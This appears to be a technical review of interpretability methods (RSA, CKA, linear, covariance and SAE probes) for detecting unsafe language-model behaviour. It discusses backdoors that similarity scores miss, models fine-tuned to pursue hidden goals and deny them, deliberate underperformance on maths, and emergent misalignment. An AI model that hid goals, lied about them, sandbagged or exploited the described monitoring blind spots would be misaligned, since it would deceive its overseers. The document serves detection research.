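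Networks that solve the same task can have different input Gram matrices, but those with the smallest possible weights all have the same one, so RSA between them is 1. Solutions that minimise the size of the hidden activations and output weights also share a Gram matrix, but usually a different one. RSA between the two kinds of solution is therefore usually below 1, even when they compute the same function.

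Braun and colleagues then asked what would push a network towards such solutions. Good performance on new data doesn't, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. Consider a network with one input, one hidden neuron and one output, whose weights multiply to 1. If each weight has independent noise with a small variance σ², the variance of the output is about

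σ²(w₁² + w₂²)x².

This is 2σ²x² with weights of 1 and 1, and about 100σ²x² with weights of 10 and 0.1. Common training rules that favour small weights have a similar effect, so trained networks probably have less freedom than the theorem allows.

Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits. They then changed its weights so that its activations on 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image.

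*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* tested a less contrived change, the extra training objective that made neurons specialise in particular digits. Over 20 training runs of each kind, specialised and unspecialised networks had the same accuracy on ordinary digits, about 98.5%. When both kinds were compared with unspecialised networks, CKA was 0.976 for each, and RSA was 0.961 for specialised networks and 0.958 for unspecialised ones. On heavily blurred digits, however, accuracy was 28.2% for specialised networks and 31.8% for unspecialised ones. This difference is statistically significant but small, and both kinds of network do badly on these images. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that RSA and CKA can miss a change in how a network works than that they can miss an important change in its behaviour.

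The best defence of inferring function from geometry comes from *Contravariance Theory*, which argues that hard tasks have few economical solutions. Suppose the outputs of two networks are related by an invertible linear map plus a constant, and neither network has redundant neurons. The paper proves that the neurons in every earlier layer must then match as well, except for a vanishingly small set of weights. This is because each nonlinear step would turn a mismatch in one layer into a difference in the next.

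On this theory, low RSA between two capable networks is often misleading. The task determines a core part of the similarities, but duplicated neurons and differences of scale can dominate the raw score. Once researchers remove these effects, RSA should agree better with regression, which measures how well one network's activations predict the other's. The paper also predicts that, among networks that perform well, regression should track behaviour better than raw RSA or CKA. A 2024 study by Bo and colleagues found the reverse, which the paper attributes to the many poorly performing networks with random filters in that study. Nobody seems to have run the decisive comparison, using only networks that perform well.

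Even if the theory is right, it gives limited support to the developer in the opening example. It implies that networks with shared outputs have shared geometry, but the developer needs the converse. It also treats outputs as equivalent when one set is the negative of the other, which would include the two networks that disagree about every statement. An honest language model and one that lies on a single topic solve nearly the same prediction task, so the theory gives us reason to expect nearly the same geometry in both.

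When outputs match only approximately, the guarantee weakens by some factor at every layer, and the paper doesn't calculate these factors for real architectures. If the error could double at each of 20 layers, the bound on the squared error would grow about a trillionfold. In transformers, the theory guarantees only that residual streams match up to a linear map and a constant. Such a map can stretch some directions more than others, so raw RSA and CKA could still be low.

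### Disagreement between RSA and CKA

RSA and CKA can support opposite conclusions about the same models, although researchers sometimes treat them as interchangeable. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) trained 14 language models to show 75 behaviours, such as answering in French or adopting a persona. For each behaviour, they kept the model's weights fixed and learned one constant vector per layer to add to its activations. They then compared how the 75 vectors were arranged in different models.

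Across all 91 pairs of models, similarity measured by RSA rose with the capability of the weaker model in the pair, defined by how well it predicted Wikipedia text. The rank correlation was 0.68. It was 0.40 for a measure of shared nearest neighbours and −0.38 for CKA. Someone using only RSA would conclude that models arrange these behaviours more similarly as they improve, but the CKA results show no sign of this. The negative correlation doesn't establish that similarity falls with capability, because the statistical test (p = 0.93) checked only for a rise.

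Part of the explanation is that RSA, in this study, ranked only the angles between vectors, whereas CKA used dot products, which also depend on the vectors' lengths. A few long vectors can therefore dominate the CKA score.

RSA and CKA scores can differ even when both are computed from the same distances. Suppose four inputs form two pairs, and the distance within each pair is 1 in both models. The distance between inputs from different pairs is 10 in one model and 1.1 in the other. The order of the distances is the same, so rank-based RSA is 1, but CKA is 0.71. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves more generally that two models can have the same order of distances, and so the same nearest neighbours for every input, but still fall below a given CKA threshold if the spacing differs enough.

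Other comparisons of similarity measures have also found only partial agreement. *Contravariance Theory* cites a correlation of 0.64 between raw RSA and raw CKA across a collection of vision models compared with brain data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) measured how consistent the similarity between pairs of models was across datasets, and found only a moderate correlation between the RSA and CKA results.

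Neither score is wrong in these cases, but CKA is more appropriate if the sizes of differences matter to later layers, and RSA with ranks if only their order does. Gröger and colleagues compared learned vectors rather than activations on a set of inputs, so their result doesn't show that the usual scores diverge in the same way. But a claim that models are converging still needs support from more than one measure, or a reason to prefer the measure used.

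### Comparing safe and unsafe models

Direct tests of RSA or CKA on safety seem to be rare. A convincing test would compare a model with misaligned, backdoored and safety-trained versions of itself, and check whether the scores track measured differences in behaviour.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) comes closest. It compared a base model with a fine-tuned version on 300 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones. At each layer, it divided the change on harmful prompts by the change on harmless prompts:

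(1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts).

In a three-billion-parameter model, the ratio was between 1.45 and 2.27 in layers 20 to 26, so fine-tuning had altered the geometry of harmful prompts more. In layers 12 to 16, it was slightly below 1. Some early layers also had high ratios, but the changes were tiny in absolute terms and the paper treats them as noise.

This is a sensible use of CKA, because the comparison with harmless prompts accounts for the general effects of fine-tuning, and the result suggests which layers to examine. The result doesn't show whether the model became more or less safe, because training a model to refuse more often could also change its activations most on harmful prompts. The ratio also doesn't show how large the change was, since CKA scores of 0.8 and 0.9 give a ratio of 2, and so do 0.98 and 0.99.

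Backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in the input, are an especially hard case. If the test inputs don't include the trigger, CKA between the clean and the backdoored model can be 1. Including a few triggered inputs may not help much. Suppose ten of the 1,000 inputs in the earlier ten-dimensional example contain the trigger. If the trigger moves their activations by 3.2 units, their typical length, in a new direction, CKA is still 0.9995, whereas moving one activation a long way in a direction the network ignored lowered it to 0.30. A developer who set a CKA threshold between these values would accept the backdoor and reject the harmless change.

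Unlearning, which aims to remove particular knowledge from a model, raises the same problem. *POUR* (2025) justifies using CKA partly by noting that mild distortions of the activations barely affect it. That stability is useful for checking that a model has kept its other abilities, but it is a drawback for checking that the unwanted knowledge is gone, because a small remaining component might be enough to recover the knowledge.

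Researchers can reduce these problems by looking at outputs as well as geometry. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) passes each layer's activations through the model's own output layer to see how much of the answer is already recoverable, and separately uses CKA to measure change in the geometry. The output-layer test would reveal the reversed output weights in the opening example, as long as the researcher used each network's own output layer.

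Ding and colleagues' method would work for safety too. Researchers could fine-tune one model in many ways, measure how often each version complies with harmful requests, and see whether CKA or RSA ranks the versions in the same order. Ding and colleagues also suggested using models with known backdoors to test interpretability tools. The scores would be most valuable if they predicted behaviour on inputs outside the test set, since developers can measure refusals on known prompts directly.

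## Detecting harmful requests, deception and false answers with probes

Researchers score a probe by how well it predicts labelled behaviour, so probes allow a more direct comparison of second-order statistics and individual features than RSA or CKA. If lying changes how activation values vary together but not their averages, a probe that uses products of those values should catch more lies than a linear probe. It sometimes does in published tests, but the probes in those tests usually differ in other ways too.

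### What each probe uses

| Probe | Score for one text | What must differ between the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | w·x + b | the average activation |
| SAE | v·z + b | the average strengths of the latents |
| Quadratic | xᵀAx + w·x + b | the average activation, or the average products of its coordinates |
| Covariance | Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼMᵢⱼ + b | the average second-moment matrix of a text's tokens |

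Here x is a single vector for the whole text, usually the activation at the last token or the average over all tokens. z lists the strengths of the SAE's latents, and M is the second-moment matrix over the tokens of one text. Training sets the weights w, v and A and the offset b.

A linear probe scores an activation x as w·x + b, so its average score for a class is w·μ + b, which depends only on the class's mean activation μ. A quadratic probe adds a weighted sum of products of coordinates, and the class average of that sum depends on the class's second-moment matrix. An MLP probe, a small neural network with a hidden layer, can also respond to other patterns in x.

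### When the class averages are equal

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that no linear probe has a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. The theorem covers convex losses, including the logistic loss that researchers normally use to train probes.

For one half of the proof, suppose honest and deceptive answers have the same mean μ. With a convex loss, the average loss over a set of scores is at least the loss at the average score. The probe's average score is w·μ + b for both classes, so giving every input that score does at least as well as using the probe.

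For the other half, start from the best constant guess, which is the share p of answers that are deceptive. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to w is then

p(1 − p)(μ_honest − μ_deceptive).

If the means differ, this is not zero, and a small step towards the deceptive mean lowers the loss.

The theorem concerns only loss, so a linear probe could still be useful when the means are equal. Suppose every honest answer has the value 0 along some direction, while three quarters of lies have the value 1 and the rest have −3. Both means are 0, but a threshold at ½ catches 75% of the lies with no false alarms. Training with a convex loss would still set the weight on this direction to zero, so an ordinary probe would miss the pattern.

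A property can also depend on the size of an activation regardless of its sign. Suppose the sign of one coordinate shows whether the model answered yes or no, and its size shows whether the answer was a lie:

| | Honest | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Answered yes | 1 | 3 |
| Answered no | −1 | −3 |

If the four cases are equally common, the coordinate averages 2 for "yes" and −2 for "no", so a linear probe can detect which answer the model gave. The average is 0 for both honest answers and lies, so a linear probe can't detect lying. The square of the coordinate is 1 for honest answers and 9 for lies, so a quadratic probe can separate them with a threshold at 5.

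A quadratic probe is a linear probe whose inputs are the coordinates, their squares and their pairwise products, so the theorem applies to it too. It can beat a constant guess if and only if the classes differ in their means or second-moment matrices. Detecting a difference that appears only in the third moment would take a cubic probe.

An SAE probe can also distinguish lies from honest answers in this example, even though their mean activations are equal. If one latent points in each direction along the axis, a ReLU gives them the strengths max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0), which add up to 1 for honest answers and 3 for lies. This works because the probe is linear in the latents, which are themselves a nonlinear function of the activation.

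Researchers may not need second-order statistics if they can choose the text. If they ended every transcript with the word "yes", the coordinate would be 1 for honest answers and 3 for lies, and a linear probe would separate the two. Adding a fixed question and answer to the end of a transcript can therefore turn a second-order difference into a first-order one.

### Averaging before or after multiplying

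A quadratic probe on averaged activations is much weaker than a covariance probe. In Goodfire's RNA example, the motif and the loop coincide in only one of the two strands, but both strands have the average activation (½, ½). A probe that averages first must give both strands the same score, even if it then multiplies the coordinates, because the product of the averages is ¼ in each case. A covariance probe can distinguish the strands because it multiplies before averaging.

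A prompt could have the same structure. One coordinate might respond to mentions of a weapon and another to requests for instructions. A message that asks how to build the weapon and one that mentions it in passing before asking for a cooking recipe could have the same average activation. However, a language model combines information from earlier tokens, so the activation at the last token may already reflect the combination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* argues that this information is compressed and filtered, and that pooling over the whole sequence recovers some information that no single token retains.

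Covariance pooling discards token order. If X is the matrix of a text's activations, with one row per token, rearranging its rows leaves XᵀX unchanged. The probe can therefore use token order only to the extent that the activations reflect it.

For activations with 4,096 coordinates, the full second-moment matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and a probe with that many weights would easily overfit. Goodfire therefore multiplies the activations by two narrow learned matrices, L and R, and computes (XL)ᵀ(XR)/T, where T is the number of tokens. If L and R each reduce an activation to 64 numbers, the result has 4,096 entries. Researchers can train L and R on labelled examples, or without labels to reconstruct the full matrix.

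Besides the 52.9% gain in R² on genomic signals, Goodfire reports that summaries learned without labels raised the area under the curve by 8.4% over plain averaging in a test on 763 terms that describe what genes do. These experiments were small, and genes may be especially favourable because they can run to thousands or even millions of tokens. The results show that second-order pooling can recover useful information, but not how much it would help a probe for deception.

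### Harmful requests

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tested higher-order probes on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts that includes many written to get past safety filters. They averaged each prompt's activations over its tokens and trained a truncated polynomial classifier, whose score is

b + w·x + Σᵣ λᵣ(uᵣ·x)² + Σᵣ κᵣ(vᵣ·x)³ + …,

up to the fifth power. Each sum has 64 terms. They trained the linear part first, froze it, added the squared terms, froze those, and so on. The result contains five classifiers in one, because a developer can stop after any power.

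The gain from adding only the squared terms would most clearly show what second-order information contributes. Oldfield and colleagues plot the score after each power is added, but their table gives it only for the full polynomial. The best numerical evidence is the score of their bilinear baseline, a separate probe that scores a prompt by xᵀ(AᵀA)x. The table reports F1 on the test prompts, which ranges from 0 to 100 and falls when a probe misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones.

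| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Degree five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.03 | 88.79 | 88.49 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.53 | 84.87 | 85.48 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.70 | 87.13 | 87.86 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.24 | 84.78 | 83.77 | 84.48 |

The bilinear probe beat the linear one on three of the four models, by half a point on average. The full polynomial gained about 0.9 points over the linear probe. These are small differences for a test set of 1,700 prompts, where chance alone typically shifts an accuracy near 90% by about 0.7 points. (Comparing probes on the same prompts reduces this noise but doesn't remove it.)

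Some of what the bilinear probe learned was also specific to its training data. On Qwen3, it scored 1.33 points higher than the linear probe on held-out prompts from the training collection, but 0.66 points lower on the test prompts. All the probes scored about 9 to 13 points lower on the test prompts than on the held-out prompts, a drop far larger than the differences between probes.

The higher-order terms helped more on some kinds of prompt. On requests about private individuals and on social stereotypes, the full polynomial was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on Gemma. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages, its F1 was 57.7, compared with 46.3 for the linear probe and 53.0 for an MLP. It wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless messages, while the linear probe flagged 12.5%. Both results come from one layer of one model, and they are for the full polynomial,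 so they don't show how much the squared terms contributed.

These experiments also test only one kind of second-order information. Because the polynomial multiplies coordinates after averaging over tokens, it would fail on the RNA example. A covariance probe might do better on the same prompts, but the comparison did not include one.

Oldfield and colleagues suggest using the linear probe for every prompt and adding the higher-order terms only when its score is uncertain. This often matched the full polynomial and took only slightly more computation than the probe alone. The design is sensible, and its success also means that a single direction classifies most prompts adequately. On Gemma, a linear probe with 5,377 learned parameters scored 86.9, about the same as GPT-4o mini, a 2024 chatbot that the researchers prompted with brief instructions. The comparison favoured the probe because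 it had trained on WildGuardMix's own labels.

Products of coordinates are also harder to explain. The contribution of coordinates i and j to a second-degree score is exactly

2 Σᵣ λᵣuᵢᵣuⱼᵣxᵢxⱼ.

A request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb scored 18.11 with terms up to the second degree, well into the harmful range. The largest contribution from any pair of coordinates was about 0.005, and the 5,376 coordinates form more than 14 million pairs. Changing the axes, which are arbitrary in the residual stream, would also change the individual terms but not the total score. Oldfield and colleagues acknowledge that the combinations of coordinates are dense and not obviously easy to interpret, and they suggest applying the polynomial to SAE latents instead for an explanation that people can follow.

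### Lies and hidden goals

Hollinsworth and colleagues compared probes on what they call knowing falsehoods, statements that a model makes but believes to be false. Their training data, FIBS, consists of 163,016 transcripts of 28 types. In nearly all of them, a reader could spot the falsehood from the transcript or from common knowledge. For example, a model might report that a test passed after a tool had returned an error.

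They trained four kinds of probe, all on the same six layers.

- The linear probe takes the activation at the last token. It fits a separate direction for each layer and averages the six scores.
- The MLP probe does the same with a small neural network for each layer.
- The covariance probe joins the six layers into one long vector at every token of the final user and assistant turns, reduces it to 64 numbers, and calculates a mean and a covariance over those tokens.
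- The axial probe is a small transformer that combines information across the same tokens and layers, without computing a covariance.

The covariance probe uses many more tokens than the linear probe and can combine layers. It also includes the mean, a first-order statistic. A difference between the two probes' scores could come from the extra tokens, the joint use of layers, the covariance itself, or the other processing steps.

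The first row of the table shows results on transcripts of the same types as the training data, using activations from Qwen3.5-397B. The other rows show results for fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.6-27B that pursue hidden goals and deny having them. All scores are AUROCs.

| Test | Linear | MLP | Covariance | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out deception transcripts | 0.925 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
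| Hidden-goal denials, median of eight models | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Model that promotes animal welfare | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Model that assumes the user is a woman | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Model that assumes the user is a man | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Model that fails maths questions on purpose | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The gap in the first row is large, but part of it comes from how the researchers calculated the scores. The linear and MLP scores are averages over six single-layer probes, and combining the six probes would probably have raised those scores. Both probes' losses were also still falling at the highest learning rate the researchers tried, so better training might have narrowed the gap.

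Capacity alone doesn't explain the rest. The MLP probes had about 6.3 million learned parameters in total, twice as many as the covariance probe, but scored lower. The axial probe had 7.3 million and scored almost the same as the covariance probe. The covariance and axial probes both use many tokens and process the layers jointly, which is probably the main source of their advantage.

The results for Kimi K3 fit this explanation. In detecting secret side tasks, the covariance and axial probes both scored 0.98, and the linear probe scored 0.89. The axial probe's equal score weakens the covariance probe's lead over the linear probe as evidence for second-order statistics. The MLP probe scored 0.94, but Hollinsworth and colleagues had chosen its training settings on another model, and those settings were not the best ones for Kimi K3.

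Researchers could separate the explanations by training the covariance probe twice on the same tokens and layers, once with only the mean and once with only the covariance. If the mean-only version did as well, the extra tokens would account for the gain.

### Denials that differ only in what the model believes

The advantage of the larger probes almost disappears on the hidden-goal denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had a particular goal, which was either its own, making a denial a lie, or another model's, making a denial honest. They removed the model's written reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" They then calculated the probe's score with the answer "Yes" and with the answer "No", and used the difference.

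The median AUROCs of the four probes are within 0.02 of each other. The linear probe did best on the model that assumes the user is a woman, and the covariance probe did best on the model that promotes animal welfare, but the confidence intervals overlap in both cases. This test therefore gives no reason to prefer second-order statistics.

The probes also did little better than asking the model directly. Hollinsworth and colleagues measured how much more probable "No" was than "Yes" as the model's reply to the question about truthfulness. This method required no trained probe, and its median AUROC was 0.91, the same as the axial probe's. With false alarms on 2% of honest answers, the axial probe caught a median of 40% of the lies, compared with 39% for the model's reply.

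The added question about truthfulness may partly explain why the linear probe did so well. It may lead the model to gather the relevant information at the last token, where a linear probe can use it. In a separate comparison on seven of the models, Hollinsworth and colleagues left out the question but kept the written reasoning. The axial probe's median was 0.94, while the medians of the deeper single-layer linear probes ranged from 0.74 to 0.86. The two comparisons also differ in the reasoning, the number of layers and the honest answers they include, so the effect of the question is uncertain.

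The eighth model is a useful check on what the probes detect. When the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs and denies doing so. When the prompt describes the user as a free customer, the model has no such goal, and the same denial is true. The axial probe's AUROC was 0.997 for the false denials and 0.745 for the true ones. At a threshold that flagged 2% of honest answers, it flagged 94% of the false denials and only 2% of the true ones. Since the weights are the same in both cases and the prompts differ by one line, the probe can't have relied on the wording of the denial or on a permanent change from fine-tuning.

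All four probes did badly on the model that answers maths questions incorrectly in English but correctly in Spanish, and the kind of statistic they used made almost no difference. Hollinsworth and colleagues suspected that the model did not believe it had this goal when nothing in the conversation involved maths. When they included one of its deliberately wrong answers earlier in the conversation, the axial probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

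### Hidden influences and thresholds

Two other tests favour probes that use many tokens. In one, Hollinsworth and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then added a hint, such as "The answer key marks D as the correct answer", and kept the cases in which the model changed its answer without mentioning the hint. To create a lie, they asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key, and supplied "Yes" as its reply.

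The covariance and axial probes consistently beat the linear and MLP probes on this task. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of honest answers, the axial probe detected between 53% and 97% of the lies in the larger models. The linear and MLP probes detected at most 42% when the models' reasoning was removed. The models lie about what caused the earlier answer, and the evidence may be in the question's tokens. The axial probe's success again suggests that access to those tokens matters more than covariance.

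The other test used politically sensitive questions on which Chinese models often give false answers. On every model except the smallest, all four probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98. But the probes performed differently when Hollinsworth and colleagues set a threshold for each one using honest transcripts from the training collection and applied it unchanged to Kimi K3. The covariance and axial probes flagged all the deceptive answers, while the MLP probe flagged 43% and the linear probe 17%. None of the four flagged an honest answer.

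An AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks answers, so a probe can have a nearly perfect AUROC even if its threshold is in the wrong place. (The thresholds also applied to the score for "Yes" alone, whereas the AUROCs used the difference between "Yes" and "No".) On this test, the covariance probe's threshold still worked in the new setting, which is what a developer needs if they can't collect labelled lies from each new setting.

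### False answers

A model can also give a false answer by mistake, without lying. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested whether activations distinguish true from false answers in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Examples in the four datasets paired a question or claim with an answer, and the probes used the activation at the answer's last token.

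Linear probes had AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000, and MLP probes differed from them by at most 0.01 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. An MLP can also use products of coordinates and more complicated patterns, so it should have done better if second-order differences between true and false answers had mattered much. The distance between the average activations for true and false answers, relative to the spread within each group, levelled off at about the same depth as the probes' scores. Both results suggest that the difference between true and false answers is mostly first-order.

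The study could not have detected a small advantage, though. Each dataset had 400 items, of which 80 were used for testing. With 40 true and 40 false answers, an AUROC near 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03. Aiersilan also reported each probe's score at its best layer, which raises the scores of both kinds of probe.

The same study included INSIDE, a detector built on a second-order statistic that Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024. INSIDE samples several answers to a question and measures how widely their activations spread. If X holds the activations of ten answers, with their mean subtracted, the score is

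log det(XXᵀ/d + 0.001·I),

where d is the number of coordinates. This is the sum of the logarithms of the eigenvalues of a small input Gram matrix. If all ten answers have the same activation, every eigenvalue is 0.001 and the score is about −69. If the answers spread evenly in nine directions, so that XXᵀ/d has nine eigenvalues of 1, the score rises to about −7. A high score means that the model's answers vary widely, which may indicate that it is guessing.

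INSIDE, a covariance-based method, had an AUROC between 0.433 and 0.529, which is no better than chance. The comparison is unfair because INSIDE generates its own answers from the question and never uses the answer that the dataset supplied, so it can't distinguish a true answer from a false one to the same question. Aiersilan makes the same point and expects methods of this kind to do better when researchers judge the model's own answers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the spread of activations helps to predict mistakes.

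*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* used probes to predict whether a model's own forecasts would turn out to be correct. On a forecasting model with eight billion parameters, covariance probes ranked forecasts about as well as attention probes, which use a learned weighted average of the tokens' activations. But the covariance probes gave more accurate probabilities, and the attention probes were overconfident.

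The best covariance probe was no better than the model's stated confidence at picking out wrong forecasts, with an AUROC of about 0.76, but it gave a more realistic estimate of how many would be wrong. The average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy was 4.4 percentage points for the probe and 9.3 for the model. When the model's stated confidence was 93%, its forecasts were right only 70% of the time.

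This advantage didn't hold on every model, and no single way of summarising the tokens was best throughout. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the best covariance probe had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.768 for a probe on averaged activations. But on GLM-4.5-Air, the featured probe was an attention probe, and the best-calibrated one was linear. In a related test on competition mathematics, probes that used only the last token before the answer reached 0.894 and 0.929 on two versions of Qwen3-8B.

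### SAE latents compared with activations

Supporters of individual features had reason to expect SAE probes to do well, especially with few labelled examples. If an SAE already has a latent for the relevant property, an SAE probe only has to find that latent, whereas a linear probe has to learn thousands of weights.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 classification tasks, including under four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. SAE probes performed best on some individual tasks. But when a selection procedure chose the best probe for each task from a set of candidates, adding SAE probes to the set did not consistently improve the results.

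In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar outcome for harmful requests. Linear probes on activations detected them almost perfectly, even in kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Probes on a small number of SAE latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones. Training the SAEs on chat data narrowed the gap but did not close it.

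One likely reason is that SAEs lose information. A linear probe can use any direction in the activation, including one that the SAE leaves out because it contributes little to reconstruction error. Another is that a broad property such as harmful intent may be spread over many narrow latents. A probe that selects the latents most useful for the training examples could then miss a type of harm that activates a different latent.

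These results count against SAEs as detectors when labels are available, but not against feature directions, since the linear probe that performed best is itself a direction. They also don't settle how well an SAE explains a detector's decision. A probe that uses ten labelled latents may be easier to check than a single direction with thousands of weights, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

### How many directions, and how stable

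*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Socha and colleagues, 2025) found that linear probes can detect deception along more than one direction in a model's activations. The researchers trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained. They could repeat this between about 20 and nearly 100 times, depending on the model, before the probes stopped working. Hollinsworth and colleagues cite the result as a reason to use more flexible probes.

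But the count doesn't show that a model has 20 to 100 separate features for deception. With two classes, the means differ by a single vector, and according to the LEACE theorem, removing that vector's direction is enough to make every linear probe fail. A trained probe generally points in a different direction from this vector because it gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each class.

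Suppose the means of honest and deceptive answers differ by (2, 2), and the two coordinates are uncorrelated with variances of 1 and 4 within each class. The best linear probe then has weights proportional to (2, ½), the difference in each coordinate divided by that coordinate's variance. If we remove this direction, the means still differ by about 1.46 along the remaining one, so a second probe can succeed. Removing the direction (1, 1) instead makes the means equal in one step. Repeatedly training a probe and removing its direction therefore finds two directions for a single difference between means, and could find many more in thousands of dimensions.

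Deception may still involve several features for other reasons. White lies could shift activations one way along some direction and forgeries the other way, so that the average was the same for all lies combined as for honest answers. A probe trained on the combined label would then not use that direction, although a separate probe for either kind of lie could. To find such features, researchers need to compare the means of different kinds of deception, as in the study of 16 kinds that found several clusters.

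A related problem is that a probe can keep working after the direction it was trained to detect has moved. Suppose the average harmful and harmless activations are four standard deviations apart, with equal Gaussian spread in every direction, and fine-tuning rotates the line joining the two averages by 35 degrees. The old probe still measures cos 35°, or 82%, of the separation, and its AUROC falls only from 0.998 to 0.990. If the averages were two standard deviations apart, it would fall from 0.92 to 0.88.

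High accuracy after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that a model still represents harmfulness along the same direction, though it may be good enough for detection if someone checks that the threshold still works. A second-order probe is more sensitive to the same rotation. If harmful prompts differ from harmless ones only in their extra variance along one direction, a probe fixed on the old direction measures cos² 35°, or 67%, of it.

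## Finding unsafe behaviour without labels, and changing it

Supervised probes work only for misbehaviour that someone has already thought to label. A developer who suspects that fine-tuning has changed a model, but doesn't know how, needs a baseline, such as the same model before fine-tuning or the model's activations on inputs the developer trusts. RSA and CKA can also compare a model before and after training, but they measure how much the geometry changed and don't show what the change is about.

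The main test case has been emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Someone who knew only the training task would not have known to look for this.

### Comparing latents before and after fine-tuning

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice in each of several domains, such as health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

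To find out what had changed, the team trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to elicit misaligned answers, and calculated for each latent

Δⱼ = average strength after fine-tuning − average strength before.

They kept the 1,000 latents with the largest increases and steered the original model with each one, adjusting the strength for each latent so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent. Ten latents stood out for producing misaligned answers. Subtracting the same directions from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment.

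The most effective latent, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" latent, responds to quotes from morally questionable characters and to jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a role. Several of the others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of deliberately bad advice. The team's explanation is that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, along with those characters' other habits.

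The toxic persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts without reducing its accuracy, whereas one of the sarcasm latents did reduce it. No single latent produced the same mix of misbehaviour as any fine-tuned model, so emergent misalignment probably involves a combination of latents.

The increase in the toxic persona latent's activation also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test first detected misalignment at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same test but had become more deceptive.

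This method doesn't need labelled activations, but it relies on prior knowledge, because Wang and colleagues already had prompts that elicited the misbehaviour and a grader that could recognise it. When they ranked latents by their change on the fine-tuning data instead of on those prompts, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100, few enough for a person to read through. But the steering step needs a measure of misbehaviour, and they don't know how well it would work without one. They also call their case a relatively easy audit, because the fine-tuning was brief and the misbehaviour obvious.

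### The replication in four open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open-weight models. They fine-tuned two versions of each model on the same subject, such as medicine, one with good answers and one with subtly harmful answers. They then compared the two versions, so changes that came from the subject itself should mostly cancel out.

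Between 7% and 27% of latents changed at all under either kind of fine-tuning, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. Even 7% of the dictionary's 131,000 latents is about 9,000, so the team looked only at the 200 largest increases and the 200 largest decreases in each subject. Most of these had no obvious connection to alignment. Some latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play strengthened, while some for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity weakened.

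The team chose about 30 candidate latents per model from their descriptions and tested them by steering. The table compares the highest rate of misaligned answers from steering any single latent with the highest rate from fine-tuning on any subject. The steering results include only settings in which at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

| Model | Candidates | Caused misalignment | Highest rate, one latent | Highest rate, fine-tuning |
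|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 27% |

Only 25 of the 126 candidates worked, but some worked very well. The strongest latent in Gemma 3 responds to attempts to make the assistant "evil" or uncensored. In three of the models, the team also steered with 50 latents drawn at random from those that had changed most. Their best misalignment rates averaged 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen candidates.

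The size of a latent's change did not predict how well it steered, so finding the causes depended heavily on the descriptions. People chose the candidates by looking for themes such as manipulation and mockery. This procedure could have missed a bad habit that didn't sound bad in a short description. The ranking also treats each latent separately, so it would not detect fine-tuning that made two latents fire together more often without changing the average strength of either.

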